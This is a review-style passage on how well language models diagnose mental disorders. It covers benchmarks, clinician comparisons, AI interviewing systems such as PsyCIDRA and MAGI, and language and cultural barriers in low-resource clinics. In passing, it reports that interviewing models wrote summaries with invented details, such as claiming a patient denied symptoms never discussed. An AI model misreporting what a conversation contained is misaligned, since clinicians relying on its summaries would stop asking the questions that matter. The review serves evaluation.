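The early comparisons with clinicians were small. Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025), in *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, tested models on two written cases that an earlier study had given to leading psychiatrists from several countries. Only 33% of the psychiatrists had diagnosed both correctly. GPT-4o and the other large models got both right, while small models misdiagnosed the subtler case as depression. This is encouraging, but two cases are too few to establish that a model is as good as an expert. Both cases had also been published before, so they may have been in the models' training data.

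In *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders*, Wang and Jiang (2026) tested CapyEngine, a purpose-built diagnostic aid. It uses GPT-3.5 to pick out the symptoms in a description, then searches a database of DSM criteria for similar entries. GPT-3.5 checks each match, including whether the symptom is described as absent. CapyEngine then ranks the disorders whose criteria matched.

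On 35 questions from medical and psychology licensing exams, CapyEngine ranked the right diagnosis first 49% of the time and in its top five 57% of the time. Three clinicians, one of them a trainee, scored 57% and 83%. GPT-4o, without any database, included the right diagnosis in its top five every time but ranked it first only 31% of the time. These exam questions might have been in GPT-4o's training data, and both models are now obsolete. Still, the gap between 100% and 31% shows how much a result can depend on whether researchers count the top five diagnoses or only the first. A list like GPT-4o's could remind a nurse of a condition she had forgotten, but it would be a poor guide to which condition to treat.

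A much better comparison covers the step before diagnosis, when the clinician decides which symptoms are present. For *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026), Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues recorded psychiatrists interviewing a trained actor who played a patient with depression, then mania, then schizophrenia. For each interview, 39 to 53 clinicians watched the video and rated 100 symptoms as absent, present or impossible to assess. The 108 clinicians who took part were mostly psychiatrists in training at three German hospitals. Ten models did the same task from transcripts. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the reference ratings.

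GPT-5.1, the best model, matched the reference on 72% of ratings, compared with 68% for the average clinician. It did better than about two thirds of the clinicians, whose scores ranged from 36% to 89%. Its lead was larger for mania (76% against 68%) than for depression (81% against 79%) or schizophrenia (60% against 58%), but all three differences could be due to chance. The researchers chose GPT-5.1 for the comparison after trying ten models in several set-ups, which tends to inflate the chosen model's score.

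The clinicians did better as a group. Their most common answer to each item was wrong in 69 of 300 ratings, while GPT-5.1 was wrong in 84. A hospital with many trainees could therefore beat the model by pooling their opinions, but a nurse working alone doesn't have that option. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on about 36% of ratings. In a simulation, using GPT-5.1 to settle these disagreements worked better than choosing at random, and for depression and mania it worked slightly better than asking a fully qualified specialist. The specialist did better for schizophrenia, probably in part because GPT-5.1 couldn't see the patient.

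These results suggest that the best models of late 2025 could extract symptoms from a good interview about as well as a trainee psychiatrist. But psychiatrists conducted the interviews, and three performances by one actor are limited evidence for any general claim.

### Clear cases and ambiguous ones

Real records rarely show exactly which fact a model has missed. *MENTALBENCH* (2026) uses synthetic cases to get round this problem. Its researchers built the benchmark in four steps:

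1. They turned the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into a structured set of rules, which covers symptoms, how many of them a diagnosis requires, how long they must last, and 87 comparisons between disorders that are easy to confuse. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist checked the rules.
2. They drew combinations of symptoms from the rules, sometimes leaving out a fact on purpose.
3. They gave each combination five sets of personal details, such as age and occupation, and varied how the symptoms showed themselves.
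4. Three language models wrote up each patient as a chart or as a first-person account.

This produced 24,750 cases of four kinds. A complete chart contains everything needed for the diagnosis, in professional language. A patient's account is more conversational and leaves out some symptoms. An undecided case fits two diagnoses and lacks the fact that would distinguish them, so the correct answer is both. A settled case includes that fact, so only one diagnosis is correct.

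Each question offered four diagnoses. For undecided and settled cases, models were told to choose one or more, and an answer scored only if it matched exactly.

| Model | Complete chart | Patient's account | Undecided case | Settled case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of cases* | *1,725* | *3,450* | *6,525* | *13,050* |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 90% | 22% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 91% | 15% | 75% |
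| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 88% | 35% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 235B (open) | 85% | 84% | 54% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 93% | 84% | 53% | 9% |

Anyone can download and run an open model, while a proprietary model is available only through the company that owns it. The first four models in the table are proprietary.

All but one of the models in the table did well on charts, and the large models' scores fell only slightly when the patient described the illness in everyday words. Scores for smaller models, those with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), fell by nearly 11 points on average. This drop could matter for clinics with poor internet connections, where a small model on a local computer may be the only practical choice.

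Scores fell sharply on ambiguous cases. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on complete charts but only 22% on cases where the evidence didn't settle the diagnosis. It did far better than GPT-4o on the complete charts but much worse on the ambiguous cases, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at keeping two diagnoses under consideration.

### Depression or bipolar disorder?

In one of the benchmark's undecided cases, a patient has been depressed for five months. The patient feels worthless, has slowed down or become agitated, thinks about death, and also has some manic symptoms. The four options are major depression, bipolar I disorder, persistent depressive disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which is a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

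Bipolar I disorder requires at least one full manic episode at some point in life. In DSM-5 that normally means a week or more of abnormally high or irritable mood and increased energy, with other symptoms such as needing little sleep, severe enough to disrupt the person's life or put them in hospital. The case mentions manic symptoms but not their duration or severity, so both major depression and bipolar I disorder remain possible. A model scores only if it names both and nothing else.

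The settled versions add the missing information. In one, the symptoms never amounted to a manic episode and the patient has no history of mania, so the correct diagnosis is major depression. In the other, the patient has had a full manic episode, so the correct diagnosis is bipolar I disorder.

A nurse could often find this out by asking how long the high spell lasted and what the patient did during it. If the patient hardly slept for ten days, talked without stopping and gave away the family's savings, that would point strongly to bipolar disorder, provided drugs or a physical illness didn't cause it. Two cheerful evenings after a good harvest would not. The most useful answer from a model would therefore name both disorders and tell the nurse what to ask, since an answer of "major depression" gives the nurse no reason to ask these questions.

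The scoring gives no credit to a clinician who names only depression, even though depression is much more common than bipolar disorder. This case also lists only four symptoms of depression, and DSM-5 requires five, so a strict clinician might say that neither diagnosis is established yet, which is not an option in the benchmark.

### Too many diagnoses or too few

Proprietary models tended to name too few diagnoses, while open models tended to name too many. In undecided cases, where two diagnoses were correct, 94% of the diagnoses GPT-5.1 named were right, but it named only 63% of those it should have. Always naming just one of the two would score 50%, so GPT-5.1 was usually committing to one too early. In settled cases, Qwen 3 235B included the right diagnosis 96% of the time, but only 57% of the diagnoses it named were right. It often failed to rule out the alternative even when the case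 contained the fact that excluded it.

When the researchers told the models to choose exactly one diagnosis, all of them did well on settled cases. Scores fell sharply when the instruction was to choose one or more, or all that applied. The models evidently had much of the knowledge needed to separate the disorders, but they were bad at judging how many diagnoses the evidence supported. *MENTALBENCH* doesn't trace the difference between open and proprietary models to anything in their training. The difference may partly reflect how many diagnoses each model tends to name. A model inclined to name two will do well on undecided cases and badly on settled ones, a model inclined to name one will do the reverse, and no model did well on both.

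Proprietary models can also list too many diagnoses when they aren't given options to choose from. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) asked four models from OpenAI and Google to list the diagnoses in 106 teaching cases, which contained 163 diagnoses in all. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, listed 233, of which 108 were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 257, of which 133 were wrong.

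Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, made fewer false diagnoses. OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, made 48, compared with 108 for GPT-4.1. The researchers also tried a self-check, in which the model reviewed its diagnoses in pairs to determine whether the patient needed both or one explained the other better. This reduced GPT-4.1's false diagnoses to 72 but also removed five correct ones. With o3-pro, it removed eight false diagnoses and nine correct ones.

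One of the 106 patients had no mental disorder, and every model gave that patient at least one diagnosis. A single case proves little. But these tests include hardly any healthy people, even though most people in a health centre's waiting room don't have a mental disorder.

The same kind of model may name too few diagnoses in one test and too many in another, depending on how the researchers ask the question. Developers of a diagnostic aid would have to test it with the exact instructions it will use, because a benchmark score from different instructions could be badly misleading.

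### "Not enough information"

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 diagnoses made with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct. Few of these studies prompted models for percentages, but the studies can show whether a model withholds a diagnosis when the notes don't support one, which is simpler and perhaps more useful to a nurse.

In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) tested how well models diagnose patients from 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, translated into English. Two psychiatrists read each note and decided whether it contained enough information for a diagnosis and, if so, at what point. A third settled their disagreements. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026.

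Even when told to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists considered inadequate. In another version, the researchers revealed each note in stages: the presenting symptoms, then the psychiatric history, the examination, any psychological tests and other relevant illnesses. At each stage a model could diagnose, ask for more information or decline to diagnose. Unless told to consider asking for more information, models seldom did so and often diagnosed too soon. Their early diagnoses were less accurate than those they made once the psychiatrists considered the information sufficient.

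Stronger warnings in the instructions reduced premature diagnoses, but the models then declined to diagnose many patients whose notes were adequate. In a clinic, that would lead to more unnecessary referrals or to nurses no longer consulting the software.

The psychiatrists agreed only moderately on what counts as enough information for a diagnosis (kappa 0.59), so some of the "premature" diagnoses were matters of opinion. But that much disagreement can't plausibly explain an error rate above 60%.

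In the German study, by contrast, GPT-5.1's typical mistake was to be too cautious. Nine of the 100 items depend on watching the patient, such as restlessness or odd movements. The model rated these as not assessable 63% of the time, which is reasonable when it has only a transcript. But it also gave that rating to 19% of the other items, compared with 11% for the clinicians' most common answers. The clinicians tended to make the opposite mistake and guess. Lenz and colleagues gave the model a "not assessable" option for every symptom, which probably encouraged caution. A model that rates several symptoms as not assessable might still give a confident diagnosis.

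In September 2026, models still often reached the correct diagnosis without completing the assessment. *KlinikeBench* (2026) scores models on whether they ask the necessary questions and take the necessary actions, as well as on the diagnosis. Across 333 clinical tasks, Claude Opus 5 made the right diagnosis 90.7% of the time but met every requirement only 29.4% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 had the same diagnostic accuracy and met every requirement 28.8% of the time. It is uncertain how far these figures apply to psychiatry, but they are a reason not to treat diagnostic accuracy as proof that a model has checked everything it should.

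### The same patient twice

A nurse should also get the same answer if she enters a patient's notes again, or if a colleague describes the patient in slightly different words. Researchers call this repeatability, and an average score can hide the lack of it. Suppose a model is tested on the same 100 patients on Monday and Tuesday, and diagnoses 60 correctly each day. The number it diagnosed correctly on both days could be anywhere from 20 to 60.

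The evidence on averages is fairly reassuring. Presacan and colleagues ran four of their models five times and saw the same overall pattern each time. *MENTALBENCH* compared scores on cases written by three language models, and the scores differed by less than two percentage points. Neither result shows how often an individual patient's diagnosis changed. Researchers could easily measure this by treating two runs on reworded notes as two psychiatrists and calculating kappa.

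Changes to the instructions can have much larger effects. In the German study, Lenz and colleagues added the official definitions of the symptoms. GPT-5.1 barely changed on the depression interview, from 83% to 81%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 84% to 68% and the open model Qwen3-Next from 84% to 58%. A developer who added the definitions to improve a diagnostic aid could make it considerably worse without noticing.

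Switching models is a further risk. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) concludes that a depression score depends more on the model giving it than on the patient. If the same is true in a clinic, a patient's score could rise or fall between visits because the supplier had switched models, and the nurse might mistake the change for a relapse or a recovery.

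## Can a model gather the information that a diagnosis needs?

When a model works from a psychiatrist's notes, the psychiatrist has already chosen the questions. If the model conducts the interview itself, it has to identify what information is missing, choose a question that would elicit it, and adjust its plan after each answer. Written cases like those in *MENTALBENCH* can test whether a model recognises that the evidence is incomplete, but not whether it would ask the right follow-up question.

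In a hospital, a psychiatrist will probably see the patient later and can ask about anything the model left out. In a rural health centre, the model's interview may be the longest conversation about mental health that the patient ever has, and a nurse with little psychiatric training may not notice what's missing.

### The same cases, with and without an interview

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they have to collect the evidence themselves. Seven models were given 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in two forms. In one, the model received the whole case, including the history, examination, test results and images. In the other, it received one sentence with the patient's age, sex and complaint, and had up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient or request tests. Another language model played the patient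 from a script and answered only the questions it was asked.

A diagnosis counts as right in the table if it named at least the correct type of disease. For the last column, the researchers removed the diagnoses from the interviews conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, and asked the other models to diagnose from those interviews.

| Model | Whole case | Own interview | GLM 5.3 Flash's interview |
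|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 80% | 54% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 50% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 75% | 39% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 58% | 24% | 48% |
| Ministral 8B | 56% | 22% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 26% | 45% |

Every model's accuracy fell by between 25 and 37 percentage points when it had to conduct the interview. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled when it worked from a better interviewer's questions, so its own questions were a large part of the problem. But even the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, missed a lot of information. GPT-6 Luna scored 28 points lower with GLM 5.3 Flash's interviews than with the whole case. Longer interviews didn't seem to help, since for most models the interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than those that ended in a correct one.

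Only 18 of the 1,000 cases were psychiatric, and the whole-case version sometimes included a test result that strongly indicated the diagnosis, so the loss in psychiatry could be quite different. The study also left out the largest reasoning models.

There is also direct evidence from psychiatry. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, by having it interview simulated patients. They used software to score each interview against a clinical checklist and rewarded good interviews.

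Thirty-two psychiatrists then played patients in 120 text consultations, and 15 others graded the transcripts without knowing which version of the model produced them. The trained model typically sent 60 messages per consultation, compared with eight for the untrained model. The graders considered the list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68% of the trained model's consultations and 33% of the untrained model's.

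Training can therefore improve a model's interviewing, but the trained model was still far from safe. In separate tests with simulated patients, it left out at least one critical question in 61% of interviews. In 256 cases designed to provoke mistakes, it underestimated an urgent risk 13% of the time, down from 31% before training. Software that scans a model's messages for dangerous advice can't catch such errors, because a question the model never asked doesn't appear in any message.

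The graders also looked for invented details, including summaries that said a patient denied symptoms nobody had discussed. A nurse who reads "denies past mania" in such a summary has no reason to ask about it. The graders found invented details in five of the untrained model's 60 consultations and one of the trained model's.

### PsyCIDRA

Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, tested free-form psychiatric interviews in Persian, first with simulated patients and then with volunteers in Iran. Their system, PsyCIDRA, divides the work between two agents, which are language models that can use software tools.

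The interviewing agent has no fixed list of questions. It keeps private notes on the evidence so far, topics covered, unresolved issues, possible diagnoses and what to ask next. It can consult ICD-11 and any of 60 short guides by experts, such as one on interviewing a guarded patient. If it detects urgent danger, it can stop the interview, show the person a message about where to get help, and alert a human reviewer.

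The diagnosing agent receives only the finished transcript. It marks each finding as present, denied, unclear or not assessed, compares the possible explanations, and proposes up to three diagnoses or none. The report is meant for an expert, and participants never saw theirs. The researchers compared PsyCIDRA with "direct prompting", in which the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did both the interview and the diagnosis with simpler instructions and without the tools. Both systems were limited to 16 exchanges per interview.

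A simulated patient who volunteers everything is a poor test of an interviewer, so the researchers restricted what their patients could reveal. They took records from MentalDx Bench and used a language model to turn each one into a character with a personality, a life story and a list of facts. Each fact had a rule for when the patient could reveal it, and patients could volunteer only 404 of the 2,480 facts.

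To check the result, two psychology experts interviewed 30 of these simulated patients and 30 simpler versions, in which a model played the patient directly from the raw record. The experts' first diagnosis was right for 29 of the simulated patients and 24 of the simpler versions. They noted excessive disclosure in three interviews with the former and 11 with the latter. But GPT-5.6 Terra both played and interviewed the patients, and a model may interpret its own descriptions of distress more easily than a real person's.

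In the table, the range in brackets shows how large the true difference could plausibly be. Where the range includes zero, chance could explain the result.

| Measure | PsyCIDRA | Direct prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, 81 held-out simulated patients | 60.5% | 51.9% | 8.6 points (−2.0 to 18.9) |
| Agreed with experts on whether to propose a diagnosis, separate groups of volunteers | 79.6% (39 of 49) | 65.4% (34 of 52) | 14.2 points (−3.3 to 30.5) |
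| The same decision, both systems reading all 101 transcripts | 80.2% | 69.3% | 10.9 points (3.9 to 18.0) |
| Diagnostic inquiry, rated 1 to 5 | 3.53 | 3.68 | −0.16 (−0.33 to 0.02) |
| Rapport, rated 1 to 5 | 4.03 | 3.81 | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.42) |
| Flow of the interview, rated 1 to 5 | 4.01 | 3.70 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) |

The researchers hadn't used the 81 "held-out" patients while developing the system. On the 53 patients they had used, PsyCIDRA got 83% right and direct prompting 74%. Changing only the interviewer produced the whole gain, while changing only the diagnosing agent raised the score by about two points. This fits Ravenda and colleagues' finding that better questions can matter more than better reasoning.

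For the human study, two psychologists read the transcripts of 101 interviews without knowing which system had conducted them. They proposed a diagnosis for 43 people and decided that the transcripts of the other 58 did not support one.

PsyCIDRA's clearest improvement over direct prompting was that it made fewer unsupported diagnoses. Both systems read the same 101 transcripts. In the 58 cases where the psychologists had withheld a diagnosis, PsyCIDRA named a disorder in 19 and direct prompting did so in 31. But 19 out of 58 is still a lot for a clinic where most people have no disorder. In the 43 cases where the psychologists did propose a diagnosis, PsyCIDRA put the same one first in 29 and direct prompting in 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

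PsyCIDRA's interviews were more pleasant but no more thorough. On ruling out physical causes, drugs and alcohol, PsyCIDRA scored 3.04 and direct prompting scored 3.57. But the two psychologists disagreed about whether PsyCIDRA had checked for these causes adequately. Almost all of the gap came from one of them, who gave PsyCIDRA 2.27 and direct prompting 3.35, while the other rated them about the same.

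At least one psychologist judged that PsyCIDRA had neglected a crisis in two of its 49 interviews, and both agreed about one of these. Neither found a neglected crisis in the 52 interviews conducted by direct prompting. The numbers are too small to show that PsyCIDRA is more dangerous than direct prompting, and the analysis excluded four interviews that ended early for safety reasons. Still, two possible failures in 49 interviews do not support letting patients use PsyCIDRA unsupervised.

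The volunteers also differed greatly from patients in a rural clinic. Eighty-eight of the 101 had a bachelor's or master's degree, and 41 of the 43 diagnoses were mood, anxiety or stress-related disorders. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the computing for an interview and report cost about $0.16.

### Why a transcript can mislead experts

Suppose a woman who is depressed had ten days of mania three years ago, and the interviewing model never asks about it. The transcript describes only low mood, poor sleep and guilt. The diagnosing model and two psychologists who read the same transcript all agree on a diagnosis of depression, which is wrong because her earlier mania indicates bipolar disorder.

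A careful psychologist might notice that nobody asked about mania and lower the rating for diagnostic inquiry, but still can't know what the woman would have answered. The psychologist is even less likely to spot an omission that nothing in the transcript hints at. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this problem of "shared omissions". It can even make a poor interviewer look accurate. If the model asks so little that the transcript supports no diagnosis, the experts will withhold one, and a system that also withholds one will be scored as correct.

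The remedy is for a clinician to interview the same person separately, without seeing the transcript, and preferably to speak to a relative too. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026), participants completed a structured interview, the SCID, as well as the interview that the models assessed. But the models only judged the interviews and didn't choose the questions. A strong test of AI interviewing would have a model choose the questions in one interview and a clinician conduct a separate interview with the same person.

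### Fixed questions or free conversation

One way to prevent omissions is to make the model follow an established interview. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAGI*, built a system around the MINI. MAGI has four agents:

- One chooses the next question from the MINI and keeps the conversation on it until the person has answered.
- One puts the question into everyday words, explains it if necessary and responds to distress.
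- One decides whether the answer meets the criterion. After five unproductive turns, it offers a choice between two fixed answers.
- One makes the diagnosis and links each criterion to what the person said.

This design makes it hard to skip a question on the list, but it doesn't help if the list leaves out a condition. Bi and colleagues tested MAGI on depression, generalised anxiety, social anxiety and suicide risk. A clinic that used only those four parts would miss mania and psychosis.

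A model can ask the right question and still misinterpret the answer. In an example that the researchers present as a success, a participant had worries "every few days", and MAGI counted this towards generalised anxiety disorder, even though DSM-5 requires worry on more days than not for at least six months.

TalkToAlba allows a freer conversation. In *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, Sikström, Boehme and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 begin with open questions and make a first guess at the diagnosis. It then went through the DSM-5 criteria for that disorder one at a time, and finally estimated the likelihood of each of nine disorders. People can start by explaining themselves in their own words, but if the first guess is wrong, GPT-4 may go through the criteria for the wrong disorder.

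The studies used different reference standards, so their accuracy figures aren't comparable.

| System | Style of interview | People | Reference standard | Main weakness of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI | Fixed, from the MINI | 1,002 interviews from university mental health services | Two psychologists' judgements of the same interviews | Can't reveal what the interview missed |
| TalkToAlba | Open, then DSM-5 criteria | 303 people recruited online | Participants' reports of a clinician's earlier diagnosis | The diagnosis may be wrong, out of date or misremembered |
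| PsyCIDRA | Free | 101 volunteers | Two psychologists' judgements of the transcript | Can't reveal what the interview missed |

MAGI's diagnoses agreed least with the psychologists' on depression, with a kappa of 0.54 to 0.62 depending on the underlying model. For the other three conditions, kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94. Accuracy for depression was about 95%, but most participants didn't have depression, so a system could score well by never diagnosing it. The researchers assessed the quality of MAGI's conversation only with simulated participants.

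In the TalkToAlba study, 248 of the 303 participants already had a diagnosis. Sikström and colleagues acknowledge that some may have told the model what their diagnosis was. Others had probably learned from their clinicians how to describe their symptoms, unlike a farmer who has never heard the word "depression". Lund University described the diagnoses as confirmed when it announced the results, but nobody had re-examined the participants.

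The study's figures for depression are also hard to reconcile. It reports a kappa of 0.54 between the model and the earlier diagnoses, but its reported sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 45% would give a kappa of only about 0.2. The study is better evidence that people will complete such an interview than that the resulting diagnoses are accurate.

Nobody seems to have directly compared fixed and free interviews in clinics where psychiatrists are scarce. A sensible compromise would be to let patients describe the problem in their own words, then require the model to ask about a short list of topics, including mania, psychosis, suicide, alcohol, medicines and physical illness.

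### What a text conversation leaves out

Even a perfect list of questions would miss some of the information a diagnosis needs. According to Presacan and colleagues, a hospital assessment also draws on the patient's visible behaviour, accounts from other people (collateral information) and medical tests.

A clinician can see that a patient is restless, unwashed or listening to a voice nobody else can hear. In simulated interviews by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gathered about 85% of the information on the main complaint but only 56% of the findings on the patient's mental state. Better questions could close some of that gap, but a patient can't always report what an observer would notice. A spoken interview doesn't necessarily help, since TalkToAlba let people talk instead of type but had no access to their tone of voice or facial expressions.

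When Presacan and colleagues chose a reference standard for their Romanian notes, they rejected the hospital's original diagnoses, partly because the doctors had met the patients and might have relied on information they never wrote down.

A diagnosis may need a relative's account, because someone in a manic episode may feel wonderful and someone with psychosis may be certain that nothing is wrong. A relative can say when the person changed and what they were like before. Ravenda and colleagues excluded patients who couldn't speak for themselves, because relatives would have had to supply the history. Their study therefore provides no evidence about those patients. A model could interview a relative as well, but the patient may not want the family to know, and some relatives are poor sources, such as a violent husband asked about his wife's distress.

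A single interview can't show how an illness will develop. A first episode of depression may turn out to be the start of bipolar disorder, but questions can't reveal a manic episode that hasn't happened yet. Schizophrenia also has a minimum duration, one month in ICD-11 and six in DSM-5, so a model can't properly diagnose it in someone who became ill last week. A return visit may therefore be more useful than asking another 20 questions at the first.

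**Examination and tests.** A model can suggest measuring the patient's temperature, pulse or thyroid function, but somebody has to do it. The suggestion is of little use if the clinic has no thermometer or laboratory.

### A man who hears his neighbours plotting

In a hypothetical case, a 26-year-old man comes to a health centre with his brother. The nurse gives him a tablet computer, on which he answers a language model's questions. He says that his neighbours are poisoning his food and that he hears them planning it at night. Further questions cover his mood, sleep, alcohol and drug use, past illnesses and thoughts of suicide. Asked whether he has ever had a fit, he says no. He thinks the trouble began a few days ago.

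A short-lived psychotic disorder is a reasonable first diagnosis from these answers. A psychiatrist who read only the transcript might well agree, but it leaves out five facts.

| Missing fact | Who could find it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| He had a fever and headache before the voices began | The nurse, by asking the brother | Physical illness came first |
| He is drowsy at some hours and agitated at others | The brother, or anyone watching him | His alertness is fluctuating |
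| He can't list the days of the week backwards | The nurse, with a simple test | His attention is impaired |
| He shook all over yesterday and then slept | The brother, who saw it | He probably had a seizure |
| His temperature is 39.4 °C | The nurse, with a thermometer | He probably has an infection |

Together, these facts point to delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness with a physical cause. Given the fever and seizure, the cause could be meningitis, another brain infection, or severe malaria. He needs emergency hospital care that day, and referring him to a psychiatric clinic the following month instead would be dangerous.

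The man's answer about fits is the most misleading item in the transcript. The question was the right one and he answered honestly, but people often don't remember having a seizure, so only someone who saw it could correct his answer. If the model records "no seizures", the next clinician may stop looking for one. The answer would be just as misleading if he had epilepsy and no infection, since psychosis can follow a cluster of seizures.

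A single test may not be enough to identify the cause either. Where malaria is common, people can carry the parasite without being ill from it, so a positive malaria test wouldn't rule out meningitis. An overactive thyroid can also cause agitation and, occasionally, psychosis, without any fever. The model could ask about weight loss, trembling and discomfort in the heat, but confirming the cause would take a blood test.

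A report that lists what is missing would be much more useful to the nurse than a diagnosis alone. In one of PsyCIDRA's recorded reports, a simulated patient had obsessive–compulsive symptoms that had worsened after an accident. The diagnosing agent ranked obsessive–compulsive disorder first, with moderate confidence, but listed a possible brain injury as unresolved and substance use as never assessed. For the man with the fever, a similar report might prompt the nurse to take his temperature. It would be safer still for the nurse to do that, check that he is fully alert and talk to his brother before giving him the tablet.

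## Do models work in the patient's language and culture?

Even with the right questions, a model still has to interpret the patient's answers correctly. Many patients in poorer countries speak languages that make up a tiny share of models' training text. They may also use idioms of distress, which are culturally shared ways of expressing suffering that may not match any diagnostic category.

One of these is the Bengali phrase "manoshik chap", which roughly means "mental pressure". It can have economic, social and spiritual meanings, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed leads project pioneering culturally grounded AI for mental health*. Suppose a woman in rural Bangladesh tells a clinic's tablet that she can't sleep because of manoshik chap. Her meaning could get lost at any of four steps.

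| Step | What could go wrong | What the nurse would see |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The software writes "chhap" (a print or stamp) instead of "chap" | A phrase that makes no sense |
| Translation | The English version says "depression" instead of "pressure" | A symptom the woman never reported |
| Idiom of distress | The model accepts "stress" and doesn't ask what lies behind it | Nothing about a debt, a family quarrel or a spirit |
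| Diagnostic criteria | The model counts the phrase as low mood or as anxiety, because it has to go somewhere | A neat diagnosis with little support |

The last two steps are difficult for people too. *Lost without translation* (Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) lists phrases that Indian patients use about their mood, collected mostly from mental health professionals. It lists "Manosik chap e achhi" ("I'm under mental stress") under depression, but "chap lagchhe" ("I feel pressure"), together with irritability, under dysphoric mania, a manic state in which the person feels irritable or miserable. A nurse therefore can't tell from the word "chap" whether the woman has depression or bipolar disorder, or is under pressure from a large loan.

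### Spoken questions in Rwanda

A large study from Rwanda tested models in Kinyarwanda, the national language, but it covers general health rather than psychiatry. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues asked 101 community health workers to record questions about typical patients. Nurses kept 5,609 of the 7,143 recordings and rejected the rest because they were inaudible or lacked information. Local doctors and nurses answered most of the remaining questions, as did five models. Experienced Rwandan doctors then rated the answers to 506 questions from 1 to 5 on each of 11 aspects.

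In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. Scores averaged only 0.15 points lower when the questions and answers were in Kinyarwanda. This excludes Meditron-70B, an open medical model, because its Kinyarwanda answers were unusable. The other four models outscored the local clinicians in both languages, though the raters seem to have preferred the models' longer answers.

Gemini scored higher on mental health, at 4.63, than on any other topic. This is encouraging for a nurse who wants advice, but the models were answering complete questions from trained health workers. They didn't have to interpret a patient's own words, and nobody compared their answers with a confirmed diagnosis.

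The study also avoided the problem of speech recognition, because linguists listened to every recording and corrected the software's transcript. The health workers were told to record somewhere quiet, which is often impossible in a clinic.

It is more informative about translation, because the linguists also checked every English version. They left only 21% of the 2,784 translations from a local tool unchanged, compared with about 96% of the 2,825 from GPT-4o. A strong general model can evidently translate a health worker's Kinyarwanda well, but a distressed patient's may be harder to translate.

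A second Rwandan study, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (2025), is designed to test the whole process from recorded speech to referral decision. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues plan to record 800 ordinary consultations, transcribe them, machine-translate the transcripts into English and give them to GPT-4. Doctors will judge GPT-4's referral decisions mainly from the transcripts, so a transcription error could distort both GPT-4's decision and the doctors' assessment of it.

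### The same Korean records in two languages

The most direct comparison between languages in psychiatry comes from South Korea. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (2025), Kim, Hwang and colleagues tested a small open model on 200 interview notes from a hospital's emergency department, 50 for each of four disorders. The model has seven billion parameters and can run on a computer without a graphics processor. It translated each note into English, then worked separately from the original and the translation, each time picking out five clues and choosing the two most likely of the four diagnoses.

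| Patients' diagnosis | First choice correct, Korean notes | First choice correct, English translations |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 31 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Bipolar disorder | 47 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Depression | 23 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Anxiety disorder | 17 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| All | 59% | 74.5% |

The result for bipolar disorder looks like an exception because, with the Korean notes, the model gave that diagnosis to 119 of the 200 patients and so was bound to find nearly all the real cases. Those 119 included 24 of the 50 people with depression, who might then have received the wrong medicine.

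The model's clues were also more likely to contain something that wasn't in the note when it worked in Korean (about 30%) than in English (13%). On 115 psychiatry questions from the Korean medical licensing exam, the model got 32% right in Korean and 46% in English.

When the researchers counted an answer as correct if either of the model's two choices was right, the gap nearly disappeared, with 90% correct in Korean and 89.5% in English. But picking two of the four options at random would include the right answer half the time.

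The model probably did better after translating the text into English itself because it understood Korean well enough to translate but had learned most of its psychiatry in English. Kim and colleagues also suggest that translating may have turned idiomatic phrases into plainer clinical terms. The translation contained about two errors per 250 words, such as "grandmother" for "mother", but the researchers judged that none would have changed a diagnosis.

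Trainee psychiatrists wrote the notes in a standard style, so most of the patients' idioms had already been turned into professional language. The study therefore tested the model on clinical Korean, and patients' own accounts could well be harder for it. The model is also small and far weaker than current ones, though some offline clinics might still need one of that size.

### African and South Asian languages

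Only a few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to have tested models on mental health in African or South Asian languages. Those described here used simulated patients, social media posts, survey answers or short phrases. None compared a model with a clinician who had examined the same patients.

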